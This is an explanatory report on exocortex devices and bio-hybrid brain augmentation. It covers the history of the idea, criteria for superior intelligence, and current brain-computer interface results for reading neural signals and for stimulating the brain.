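# Exocortex devices and bio-hybrid brain augmentation as a route to superior human intelligence

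## What an exocortex and a bio-hybrid brain would be

An exocortex is an artificial extension of the brain that takes part in thinking and integrates with the brain "as seamlessly as parts of the biological brain integrate with each ..." (Sotala and Valpola, 2012). *Coalescing Minds*, the paper that set this condition, proposed the device as a way to merge two people's minds, but the definition applies equally to a device that helps one person think better.

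A bio-hybrid augmentation adds living cells or tissue to the brain, alone or combined with electronics. Examples would be lab-grown neurons implanted inside the skull, or cultured brain tissue kept outside the body and wired to the brain. "Exocortex" describes how closely the added part works with the brain, while "bio-hybrid" describes its material. One device can be both, but a silicon chip could be an exocortex with no living parts, and a graft that never takes part in the patient's thinking is only bio-hybrid, even if it survives for years.

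Nobody has built an exocortex. Ben Houston, who says he coined the word, wrote in *Origins of the Term Exocortex* (2025) that neural implants, cognitive prosthetics and persistent AI systems all point towards one, but that none yet qualifies.

### The biology behind the definition

A neuron is a cell that signals by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Each spike runs along a fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain learns largely by changing the strength of synapses. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, and its areas specialise in functions such as vision, hearing, movement or planning. In humans, most of the cortex is neocortex, the part that evolved most recently. The hippocampus, one of the structures beneath the neocortex, forms long-term memories that the cortex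 gradually takes over.

Distant brain areas communicate through long axons with fatty sheaths that speed up the signal. Bundles of these axons make up the white matter. In a LessWrong forum essay on ways of raising human intelligence, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says white matter makes up about half the volume of a human brain, compared with a tenth of a rodent's. Because long axons also use a lot of energy, he infers that fast communication between many distant points must matter a great deal to thinking. The inference is plausible but indirect, because a bigger brain needs disproportionately more wiring just to stay connected.

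The corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two hemispheres, contains 200 to 250 million axons. Cutting it produces a split brain. Sotala and Valpola believe the patient then has two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences and control of movement, though not every neuroscientist agrees. They expect that joining two minds would take a number of connections of the same order as the callosum's, "probably at least millions". Benson-Tilsen thinks an implant would need more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving, and he counts fewer than ten thousand on the implants available when he wrote. Both estimates of the connections needed are based on analogy, not on experiments that varied the number of connections and measured the effect on thinking.

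Plasticity, the brain's capacity to change its connections with experience, also matters. Much of it disappears as the brain matures. An adult who loses the patch of cortex that handles colour stays colour-blind, while a small child with the same injury would most likely go on to see colours. An exocortex fitted to an adult therefore has to work with a brain that has already specialised. Sotala and Valpola suggest that the exocortex could do more of the adapting, for instance by supplying new areas that have not yet specialised. Their wider case for integration depends on the claim that all cortical areas run variants of one algorithm.

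### What lies just outside

Phones and AI assistants are the most familiar way of adding to a mind. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), called such tools "very literally brain extenders". Houston is stricter, saying that they extend what a person can do but stay outside the loops that steer attention, retrieve memories and correct faulty reasoning. An assistant that is always on is harder to classify. A commenter under Benson-Tilsen's essay imagines giving an AI model a month of what a person sees and hears, and letting it interject in conversations through an earbud. The philosopher Andy Clark, in Edge's *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, argues that the line between tool and user becomes "flimsy" once the two continually adapt to each other. The earbud still fails Sotala and Valpola's condition, because its contributions arrive as speech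 that the wearer must listen to and interpret, like a colleague's remark.

Medical implants can act directly on the nervous system. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve through 16 to 22 electrodes, and many users can follow everyday speech without lip-reading. It doesn't count as augmentation because it restores a function that other people have. A prosthetic hippocampus is harder to classify. It would be part of the process of remembering and might integrate very closely with the brain, but a patient whose memory it only restored would remember no better than when they were healthy. The same device would count as augmentation if it improved memory beyond that level.

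Genetic enhancement changes the instructions that the brain's own cells follow to grow and work, without adding any parts. Usually this means choosing or editing an embryo's genome. Editing genes in a living adult's brain is also genetic enhancement, though it is closer to the subject because it would improve an existing mind. Benson-Tilsen optimistically puts the maximum gain from adult editing at two or three standard deviations (SDs), because many genes are no longer active by adulthood and many cells would never receive the edit. Grafting in neurons would be bio-hybrid augmentation because it adds tissue, even if a laboratory had edited the neurons' genes beforehand.

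Mind uploading means running a human mind as software on a computer, without the biological brain. Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex could gradually lead to this by taking over one function after another as the brain ages and fails, until the person exists only in the exocortex. They use the term "partial upload" for a person who has moved a large part of their brain's functions into the exocortex while the rest remain in living tissue. In this report, such a person still counts as augmented as long as the living brain does some of the thinking. A complete upload falls outside that definition, and it would take more than an exocortex because the regions outside the cortex would also need replacements.

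### Where the idea came from

The American psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and that the partnership would think as no human brain had ever thought. He contrasted this with the "mechanically extended man", whose machines only extend his arm or eye. His evidence was a 1957 log of his own working hours, in which about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and making other people's measurements comparable. He admitted that this was a sample of one. He asked for shared computer time, larger and better organised memory, languages that both sides could use, and improved input and output equipment, but not for surgery. He also conceded that machines alone would probably outdo the brain at most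 of its functions eventually. The partnership would fill the interim, which he thought might last ten years or five hundred.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote about amplifying intelligence in 1956. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) presented "intelligence amplification" alongside AI as a route to superhuman intelligence, and guessed that it would be much easier. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so "building up from within ourselves" should be easier than first finding out what we are and then building a machine that is all of it. Most of the projects he listed involved ordinary computing, such as mixed human and computer teams at chess tournaments. He was more guarded about direct links to the brain. He thought a link of 100 bits per second would help stroke patients and might work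 even with imprecisely placed contacts. Tapping the optic nerve might yield about a million bits per second, but only with an enormous web of electrodes in exactly the right places, and adding a fast connection beyond the brain's existing paths would be far harder still. These remarks weaken his argument, because starting with a working brain spares engineers from designing a mind but leaves them without a ready-made way to connect a computer to it.

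The word "exocortex" came a few years later. Houston says that he coined it in late 1999 as an undergraduate in cognitive science, registered it as a web domain, and published a definition on the site Everything2 in May 2000. But a comment, evidently his own, on the False Positives blog post *Found Words* (2005) dates the coinage to October or November 1998 and adds that several people had coined the word. Both accounts mention the May 2000 definition, so that is the safest date. The definition described an organ outside the brain that aids high-level thinking. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) popularized the word in the looser sense of a cloud of software agents around a person. In 2005 Houston thought that the encyclopedia entry he had just written focused too much on neural implants. Twenty years later he complains that people apply the word to almost any close coupling of brain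 and machine, and he reserves it for a system that helps to regulate thought. Sotala and Valpola's condition is easier to apply than his, since it concerns how closely the parts work together, whichever of them is in charge.

Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known form. In the Fortune interview he expected computerised devices the size of blood cells to enter the brain through the bloodstream in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud, where extra neocortex would run. His later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, moves the large expansion to about 2045, and he kept to that date when Science Friday, an American radio programme, asked him about it. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, which calls the forecast "fanciful", he expects interfaces that extend the neocortex with layers of virtual neurons. The review also quotes his condition that people will engineer these interfaces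 "aided by superhuman AI", so on his account superhuman AI comes before the expanded brain.

### Three bars for superior intelligence

"Superior" can mean at least three things, and a result that establishes one of them may say nothing about the others.

The lowest standard for superior intelligence is that a person outperforms their earlier self. For a patient, the comparison must be with their abilities before the illness or injury, because otherwise every successful treatment would meet the standard.

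The next standard is that the person outperforms the best unaided humans. Benson-Tilsen sets this at seven standard deviations (SDs) above the mean in cognitive capabilities, or an IQ of 205 on a scale with 15 points per SD. A normal curve puts about one person in a billion above six SDs and one in a trillion above seven. Among some eight billion people, we would therefore expect about eight above six SDs and only about a 1% chance of anyone above seven. These estimates assume that ability follows the normal curve far beyond the range where anyone can check it, so seven SDs is better read as "beyond anyone now living" than as a measurement. Benson-Tilsen chose this level because he believes that steering the arrival of human-level AI requires solving philosophical problems that the present population cannot solve in the few decades available. He stops at seven because each further change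 to the process that creates humans adds risk.

He also doubts that brain-computer interfaces can reach his target, and puts his hopes in germline editing. One commenter objected that the target was too high, because raising the average by two SDs would put many more clever people to work on the next improvement. Someone replied that a suddenly cleverer adult would still need perhaps ten years to master a new field. If that is right, passing the lowest bar doesn't lead quickly to the next one.

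The highest bar is for the augmented person to match a superior AI. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, so this bar would keep rising while the other two stay roughly fixed. Vinge also distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He suggests that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not reach one human insight in a thousand years. An exocortex that only sped up signalling might likewise make a person's thinking faster without making it better in kind.

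To clear any of the bars, a person's own thinking must improve, not only the output of a tool they use. Without this requirement, the bars would be nearly useless. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, so computer users would have cleared the lowest bar, and on paper perhaps the middle one, more than thirty years ago. Anyone who read out a superior AI's answers would clear the highest.

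Sotala and Valpola illustrate the difference with an economist who needs a fact from physics but doesn't know it is relevant. A search engine or a physicist colleague can't help much, since the economist has no reason to ask. If the economist's brain were joined to the physicist's, the connection could occur to them as an idea does when it draws on two things a person already knows. Clark expresses the intuition behind this difference in the remark, "I do not really 'use' my brain." The lowest bar therefore requires the person to understand or notice more than before, not just retrieve more. The middle one requires the person's own mind to overcome the best humans' advantage in judgement and originality. The highest requires the person to take part in the superior thinking, whereas an AI's user only receives its conclusions.

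### The steps in order

To gain intelligence in this way, a person would need all of the following to work.

1. **Read.** A device records what neurons are doing, in enough detail for the added part to use.
2. **Write.** Signals go the other way, by making neurons fire or changing their firing, and they mean something to the brain when they arrive.
3. **Connect.** The links number perhaps in the millions and last for years. Benson-Tilsen notes that electrodes tend to kill the neurons where they go in, which is one reason to try living cells as connectors.
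4. **Add capacity.** Something at the far end does useful work, whether software or tissue. Benson-Tilsen sees the main obstacle to software here, because nobody knows how to program transformations that a brain would find useful. Living neurons can already organise themselves when they connect with others.
5. **Integrate.** The brain and the added part learn each other's signals. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take days at the very least, and more likely months or years.
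6. **Choose a function.** Designers decide which ability to extend, for example memory, attention or reasoning. Extra memory might do little for a person whose weakness is judgement.
7. **Test.** Researchers compare the augmented person with their earlier self, with the best unaided people and with the best AI, on tasks that the added part cannot simply answer on its own.

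## Reading signals out of the brain

A device that reads the brain converts voltages far below a thousandth of a volt into commands that a computer can carry out. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe the whole process in one man, T15. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. When he joined the trial at 45, only expert interpreters could understand his speech.

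### From electrode to command

In 2023 surgeons placed four arrays in the part of T15's motor cortex that controls the muscles of speech. Each array has 64 silicon needles, each 1.5 millimetres long and serving as one electrode, so the device has 256 channels. A needle picks up the voltage in the tissue around its tip, which jumps briefly when a nearby neuron fires a spike.

Hardware amplifies the voltage and samples it 30,000 times a second on every channel, about 7.7 million readings a second in all. Software keeps only the frequencies between 250 and 5,000 hertz, where spikes show up, and removes noise that the electrodes on an array share. It counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold of 4.5 times that electrode's typical fluctuation. It doesn't work out which neuron fired, so one channel's count may include spikes from several neurons. For every 20 milliseconds of brain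 activity, it produces 512 numbers, a spike count and the power of the filtered signal for each electrode.

These numbers go to the decoder. T15's current speech decoder is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Card and colleagues trained it on sentences he had copied from a screen or confirmed as correct. Every 80 milliseconds it produces a probability for each of 39 speech sounds, for silence, and for a blank that helps line up sounds with the recording. Language models then search a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the most likely sentence. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on T15's own can read them aloud. Two other decoders use the same electrodes to turn imagined movements of his right hand into cursor movements and clicks.

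Some of the accuracy comes from the language models' statistics of English, not from T15's neurons. Because of these models, even a wrongly decoded sentence consists of real words in a passable order, such as "the premium waters for the anna doll", so a listener can't always tell that it is wrong.

### Where the sensor sits

A spike fades within a fraction of a millimetre, so the distance between sensor and neuron largely decides what a device can record.

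| Route | What it picks up | Channels | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp cap (EEG) | The blurred sum of activity across centimetres of cortex | Up to about 256 | None |
| Electrodes in a blood vessel | The summed activity of nearby cortex, through the vessel wall | 16 in Synchron's Stentrode | A catheter through the jugular vein |
| Surface grid | The summed activity of a small patch under each contact | 253 in a speech implant of 2023 | An opening in the skull, but nothing enters the cortex |
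| Penetrating electrodes | Spikes from single neurons or small groups | 256 in T15, 421 in Paradromics' Connexus, 1,024 in Neuralink's N1 | An opening in the skull, and electrodes pushed into the cortex |

*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that electrodes in blood vessels can deliver about 1 bit per second and grids on the brain's surface about 10, and reports more than 200 for the Connexus. It is a poster by Paradromics, which makes the Connexus, and the figure of 200 comes from a preclinical benchmark, so it doesn't measure how fast a person could communicate. The first long-term human implant of the Connexus was only in June 2026, according to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese industry commentary.

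Recording from outside the head avoids surgery. Meta trained a decoder called Brain2Qwerty v2 on about 22,000 sentences typed by nine volunteers, who each spent ten hours in a scanner that measured their brain's magnetic field. The volunteers typed with working hands, so the experiment leaves open whether a paralysed person could use the system. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) warns about comparing such results, because a decoder that outputs text may have picked one sentence from a list of candidates, transcribed word for word, or reconstructed only the meaning, and each needs a different test.

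The implants carry different kinds of surgical risk. Synchron threads its electrodes through a vein and avoids opening the skull. Vance's *The Merge* recounts that for Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, a surgeon removed a circular piece of skull and a robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex. Elon Musk, the company's founder, wants the threads to go through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without the surgeon removing it, according to an announcement quoted in Fox News' *Elon Musk shares plan to mass-produce brain implants for paralysis, neurological disease*. Any design that requires opening the skull carries a risk of bleeding and infection. T15's implant also leaves a permanent opening through the skin, because wires connect it to sockets on his skull.

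The trials are still too small to measure rare harms. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to 钛媒体. Even if none had suffered a serious complication, a group of that size could only rule out a true rate above roughly 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A person who cannot speak may reasonably accept that uncertainty, having much more to gain than a healthy person hoping to think somewhat better.

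### Counting the bits

Researchers usually measure cursor control on a grid of squares. One square lights up, the participant selects it, and another lights up. With N squares, the achieved bit rate is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − wrong) / seconds

The logarithm gives the information in one choice, so doubling the number of options adds about one bit. The formula uses N − 1 because it comes from typing, where one key only deletes. It subtracts errors because the typist needs one extra correct selection to delete each wrong one. Suppose someone selects 60 right targets and 2 wrong ones in 60 seconds on a grid of 36. The rate is log₂(35) × 58/60 = 5.13 × 0.97, or about 5 bits per second.

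The bit rate depends on the grid as well as the user. On a 14 by 14 grid of small squares, T15's neural cursor reached 2.90 bits per second and an eye tracker reached 0.80. On a 6 by 6 grid with larger squares, the eye tracker reached 2.59 and the neural cursor 1.67. The bit rate alone is also a poor guide to how quickly someone is choosing. Eleven bits per second would take more than two correct selections a second among 36 targets, but only slightly more than one among a thousand.

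### Cursor control and the 50,000-hour decoder

BrainGate, the academic consortium that runs T15's trial, reports 3.7 bits per second in 2017 for a participant who typed 39 correct characters a minute. Arbaugh scored 4.6 in his first research session in 2024 and later 8.0, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). By October 2026, Neuralink's record was 11.32, set by a participant known as P15. Two others also beat the previous record of 10.39, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026).

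Neuralink claims that a score of 11.32 exceeds the performance of most able-bodied people. ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet that reproduces the company's 2 October announcement, notes that nobody has independently checked the comparison. Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 with a computer mouse in 2024, so the claim is believable for this one task.

The record accompanied a new way of training decoders. To calibrate a decoder, a participant normally aims at known targets while software matches the brain activity to each movement. Neuralink's participants spent about 55 minutes a week on this. Their implants had also produced more than 50,000 hours of recordings, over 9,000 of them from the first participant. Most of these recordings had no labels showing what the person was trying to do. Neuralink used them to train encoders, networks that find recurring patterns in unlabelled activity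 and convert noisy, drifting spikes into a steadier code. A decoder that starts from this code needs fewer labelled examples.

Calibration fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week for some participants, but not all. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a participant could use a decoder last calibrated about 20 months earlier. These are the company's own results.

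It is less clear whether one person's recordings can improve decoding for another. Neuralink moved a model from participant P9 to participant P2 with 99 per cent of its internal settings frozen, and the model still outperformed P2's existing decoder, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. But Chip.pl reports that models trained on several participants' pooled data have not yet improved live control. Both could be true if the transfer worked in a single test but not in regular use. In academic research, *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes a model trained on 2,000 hours of pooled recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, which improved decoding on eight tasks. If decoding does not carry over between brains, each new exocortex user would have to supply most of the training data.

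### Speech, spoken and silent

Over 19 months, T15 used his implant at home without researchers present for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. With his earlier methods, he communicated 6.8 words a minute through an expert interpreter and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse.

Card and colleagues also report that he reached 99.2 per cent word accuracy when copying sentences from a screen, but this figure shouldn't be paired with the speed of 56 words a minute. In benchmark sessions he exceeded 99 per cent while vocalising at about 31 words a minute. Mouthing the words silently tired him less and raised his speed to about 50 words a minute, with 96.5 per cent accuracy. In everyday use he marked 53 per cent of sentences as exactly right straight away, corrected another 13 per cent, and rated 26 per cent mostly correct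 and about 8 per cent wrong.

Neuralink reports that one participant reached 75 words a minute with 5.8 per cent errors in his first week, according to the Russian news report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). Speed has barely changed since 2023, when one team reached 78 words a minute with a surface grid and a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and another reached 62 with penetrating electrodes and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* compares both speeds with about 160 words a minute in natural conversation. The clearer advances since 2023 are in accuracy and in months of unsupervised use.

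Better decoders account for part of this progress. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, replaced the separate sound and language stages with a single trainable system, and cut the word error rate for systems of this kind from 24.69 to 10.22 per cent. Surface grids have also gained functions. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* reports that people with paralysis used one implanted grid to control an avatar's speech and gestures at the same time.

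All of these systems rely on attempted movement. Inner speech, the words a person says silently to themselves, would be less tiring to use and seems much closer to thought. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes recordings from four participants and a decoder that could recover their imagined sentences in real time. Inner and attempted speech produced very similar patterns in motor cortex, but one component of the activity, which the researchers call "motor intent", distinguished them.

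The researchers also tested whether the decoder could pick up words that participants meant to keep private. It detected some of these words when participants counted or recalled a sequence, and the researchers then demonstrated ways to block this. People tend to do both tasks in words, so the result is not evidence that motor cortex also reveals unspoken judgements or half-formed ideas.

### How reading fails

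Implanted electrodes can move. Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* describes Neuralink's N1 as having 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, a number of the threads pulled back out of his brain. His best daily bit rate, which had climbed from about 4 to 8 bits per second, dropped to about 2 as a result.

Neuralink restored Arbaugh's score to around 8 without operating again, by making the recording software more sensitive to the combined activity of many neurons and improving the decoder and user interface. The figure in the headline of Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* is Arbaugh's own estimate. If he was right, about ten threads with some 150 electrodes were enough for that performance. Cursor control apparently needs far fewer channels than the implant provides, which is good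 news for patients and a reason to doubt that more channels will automatically mean more output.

Scarring weakens the signal more slowly. The brain treats an electrode as an injury, and the tissue that forms around it can separate the tip from living neurons. The recorded spikes then shrink until they no longer cross the detection threshold, and fewer channels remain useful. Card and colleagues saw little sign of this in T15, in whom more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes after 19 months. Paradromics claims more than four years of reliable recording in animals. An exocortex would have to last for decades, far longer than either of these periods.

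A decoder can start making more errors even when every electrode works and the channels still record plenty of spikes. Neurons shift slightly against the electrodes and the brain's own activity changes, so the pattern that meant "left" last month means something a little different today. Engineers call this drift and usually correct it by recalibrating the decoder. In T15, the overall pattern of speech activity stayed recognisable for more than 18 months on three of the four arrays, but his speech decoder still needed constant small updates, which software made in the background from his own sentences. Calibrating his cursor took more of his time, although a better decoder cut this from about 17 minutes a day to 9.

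Long use therefore doesn't prove a stable signal. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) makes this distinction in its comparison of long-term speech implants, and classes the first eight months of home use from this line of work as sustained performance with recalibration. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* also describes a study in which a fixed decoder lasted three months in a man with a surface grid, but it recognised only six spoken commands. Each command carries at most 2.6 bits, and a decoder with so few categories can tolerate a lot of drift before it confuses them, so the result may not hold for a full vocabulary.

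### Ten bits per second

If engineers solved all of these problems, how much faster could a person communicate? *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whether people are typing, moving, perceiving or remembering. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) applies this estimate to brain implants.

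The estimate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. For typing, it multiplies the number of characters per second by the information in each character. How hard the person hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. If a character of English carries roughly one bit, T15's 56 words a minute amount to 5 to 6 bits per second, and ordinary conversation to about 16. Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits per second falls between the two.

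One objection is that this definition leaves out most of what a brain does. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, but each turn also requires them to position their fingers, adjust their grip and check the result by eye. Jiang agrees, and explains the low figure by arguing that the brain needs to select only a goal because practised movements, the spinal cord and the body itself handle the detail. On this account, ten bits per second is an estimate of how fast people make choices that matter to a task, and is little guide to the brain's total processing.

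A second reply is that every measurement comes from people using ordinary bodies. The brain might form plans much faster than the hands and mouth can carry them out, and an implant could read those plans directly. Jiang calls the size of any such surplus an open empirical question, but gives an evolutionary reason to expect a modest one. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume while their rhythms have kept much the same frequencies, perhaps because the muscles they control still contract at similar speeds. A brain that evolved to run a body may never have needed to plan much faster than the body could act. This argument is suggestive at best, since rhythms constrain the timing of brain activity more directly than the amount of information it carries in parallel.

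The cursor results are a rough test of whether slow hands are the main obstacle. P15's implant bypassed his hands, but he scored only about 13 per cent higher than engineers using a mouse. A larger gain would be likely if slow hands were the main obstacle. The test is far from decisive, though, because the grid task also requires the user to see and recognise each target, and a better decoder might raise the score further.

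Prediction could help by completing a sentence before the person has spelled it out. But Jiang argues that a decoded word counts as communication only once the person has selected or approved it. A word may be active in the brain as one of several candidates, or because the person has decided not to say it. As implants record more, they produce more candidates, and the person still has to choose among them.

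If the estimate holds, faster output changes a paralysed person's life but does little for a healthy person's thinking. T15 went from under 7 words a minute to 56, while a healthy speaker already manages about 160. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink with a very high channel count might eventually match a phone call. The estimate also weakens Musk's case that implants would widen the channel between people and AI, at least for what people send.

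An exocortex, however, would need to read more than deliberate choices. The 200 million or more axons between the two hemispheres carry signals that nobody consciously selects, and a limit on deliberate choices doesn't obviously apply to them. Jiang notes that richer recordings could pick up shifts of attention, error signals and actions the brain is still choosing between. An exocortex could use such signals without waiting for the person to put anything into words. Most of the results above come from motor cortex, where the brain has largely settled what to do or say. An exocortex would have to record from areas where the person is still working that out, and success with cursors and speech is weak evidence that decoders would perform as well there.

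## Writing signals into the brain

To send anything back to the brain, an exocortex has to make neurons fire or change how they fire. Electrodes can stimulate neurons as well as record from them, but the signals they produce are much cruder than the ones neurons send each other.

### How a pulse makes a neuron fire

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 thousandths of a volt more negative than the outside. A negative pulse from a nearby electrode lowers the voltage outside the cell, which reduces the voltage difference across its membrane. If the difference shrinks enough, channels in the membrane open, sodium ions rush in and the neuron fires a spike. A second pulse of the opposite sign then removes the charge, because leftover charge would drive chemical reactions that harm the tissue and the electrode.

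Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, explain that much of the spread comes from axons. An electrode can fire a neuron whose body lies some way off, because its axon happens to pass the tip. Early researchers pictured a sphere of activated tissue that grows with the current:

I = k × r²

In the formula I = kr², I is the current, r is the distance it reaches and k is a constant. *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* (Fine and Boynton, 2024), a paper on stimulating the visual cortex, uses a k of 675 microamps per square millimetre, taken from earlier physiology. At that value, 10 microamps reach about 0.12 millimetres and 100 microamps about 0.38. A sphere with the larger radius contains thousands of neurons and tens of millions of synapses. The current makes only some of those neurons fire, along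 with others outside the sphere, depending on the direction of their axons and the local wiring.

When a neuron fires, its spike goes to all its synapses, usually thousands, so an electrode can't stimulate just one synapse and can rarely stimulate just one cell. The brain learns by adjusting synapses separately, and electrical stimulation isn't that precise.

### How much charge tissue can take

The danger depends on the charge in each pulse and on how tightly the electrode concentrates it. Robert Shannon (1992), in *A Model of Safe Levels for Electrical Stimulation*, fitted a rule to animal experiments:

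log₁₀ D = k − log₁₀ Q

Q is the charge per pulse in microcoulombs, and D is that charge divided by the electrode's area in square centimetres. Here k is a safety constant, unrelated to the k above, and 1.5 is a cautious value. For a contact just over a millimetre across, that value allows about 0.56 microcoulombs per pulse, or 2.8 milliamps for 200 microseconds.

Shannon's rule poorly predicts tissue damage from the tiny tips of penetrating electrodes. McCreery and colleagues (2010), in *Neuronal loss due to prolonged controlled-current stimulation*, tested such tips in cats for eight hours a day over 30 days. Pulses of 2 nanocoulombs (thousandths of a microcoulomb) caused no detectable loss of neurons. Continuous pulsing at 4 nanocoulombs killed neurons out to at least 150 micrometres from the tip, and pausing every other second reduced the damage.

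Studies of touch in humans use pulses of up to 100 microamps for 200 millionths of a second. These deliver 20 nanocoulombs, five times the charge that harmed the cats. The participants receive the stimulation in short bursts, and some have had useful sensations for as long as seven years. An exocortex in constant use would stimulate the brain on a schedule closer to the cats' than to the participants'. Hu and colleagues warn against treating the currents used so far as universally safe, because stronger or longer stimulation can kill neurons and change the current needed for an effect.

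### Electricity, light and ultrasound

| Method | Precision | Depth | Speed | Use in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical pulses | Scattered cells around the electrode | Wherever a surgeon can place an electrode | Milliseconds | Routine in cochlear implants and deep brain stimulation, experimental for artificial touch and sight |
| Light on genetically altered neurons | Chosen cell types, and in animals chosen single cells | About a millimetre, or deeper through an implanted fibre | Milliseconds | Early trials, mainly in the eye |
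| Focused ultrasound | A region a few millimetres across | Deep structures, through the intact skull | Often seconds or longer to take effect | Experiments in volunteers, without surgery |

To stimulate neurons with light, researchers first give them a gene for a light-sensitive channel, usually carried by a harmless virus. A flash of light then opens the channel and the cell fires. Marshel and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, aimed light at small sets of chosen neurons in mice, and the mice responded as though they had seen a particular pattern. Of the methods covered here, this one comes closest to stimulating the cortex cell by cell. But it requires gene therapy in healthy brain tissue, which also scatters the light. The eye is an easier place to start because it is transparent, and Fine and Boynton mention one trial there that restored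 limited vision.

Ultrasound avoids surgery and gene therapy, but researchers still disagree about how its pressure waves change a neuron's firing. *Transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation of human primary visual cortex* (Lee et al., 2016) reported that volunteers saw flashes of light. The ultrasound beam's focus is several millimetres wide and covers far too many cells to carry a detailed message, though engineered molecules might one day limit which cells respond.

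### Sound and touch

A cochlear implant can convey everyday speech with only 16 to 22 electrodes. So few are enough because the inner ear lays out pitch along its length and speech remains intelligible when heavily simplified. In *Speech Recognition with Primarily Temporal Cues*, Shannon and colleagues (1995) reduced sentences to four bands of noise that rose and fell in loudness, and listeners with normal hearing still understood them. Music tolerates this simplification much less well, and many implant users find it disappointing.

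Producing a sense of touch requires electrodes in the sensory cortex. Participants feel tingling, numbness or pressure in the part of the hand that the stimulated neurons normally serve, and stronger or faster pulses generally feel more intense. *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher et al., 2021) describes a paralysed man who had 64 such electrodes and controlled a robotic arm through other electrodes. When the arm's sensors set the strength of stimulation, his typical time to grasp and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10.

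Better timing of the stimulation improves the sensation. Skin sends a burst of spikes when it first meets an object and fewer while the pressure holds steady. Hu and colleagues describe stimulation that copies this burst, which helped three participants distinguish smaller differences in pressure and felt more natural to them. Coordinated pulses on several electrodes have also let two people feel edges, curves and movement across the skin. Under continuous stimulation, however, a sensation can fade in less than a minute. This is a more serious problem for a device meant to supply a steady stream of information than for someone holding a cup.

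### Spots, letters and Blindsight

Stimulating the visual cortex makes a person see phosphenes, which are small spots or streaks of light. The cortex contains a distorted map of the visual field, so an electrode's position roughly predicts where the phosphene appears. According to *Multichannel stimulation module as a tool for animal studies*, surface electrodes need milliamps of current and must have contacts millimetres wide so that the current doesn't split water in the tissue, while penetrating electrodes can work with tens of microamps.

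Early devices provided useful sight with very few electrodes. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes a prototype that presented braille letters through six surface electrodes. Its user read them with 73 to 85 per cent accuracy. A later 64-electrode array let a blind person walk between objects in a room. *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness* lists system failures, infections and seizures among patients with some of these early devices.

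Safety has since improved. Surgeons implanted Orion, a surface device with 60 electrodes, in six blind people in 2018 and 2019. Koff (2026), in *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*, reports that fewer than 4 per cent of its electrodes failed over six years and that the only serious complication was an early seizure. With the device on, participants were better at noticing movement and at finding targets, which *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes as fist-sized.

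The CORTIVIS research implant has 96 penetrating electrodes. According to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, 88 of them produced phosphenes in a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years, and electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate phosphenes. After training she recognised the letters I, L, C, V and O, which are among the simplest shapes in the alphabet. *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses* treats these as the limit of what she could read.

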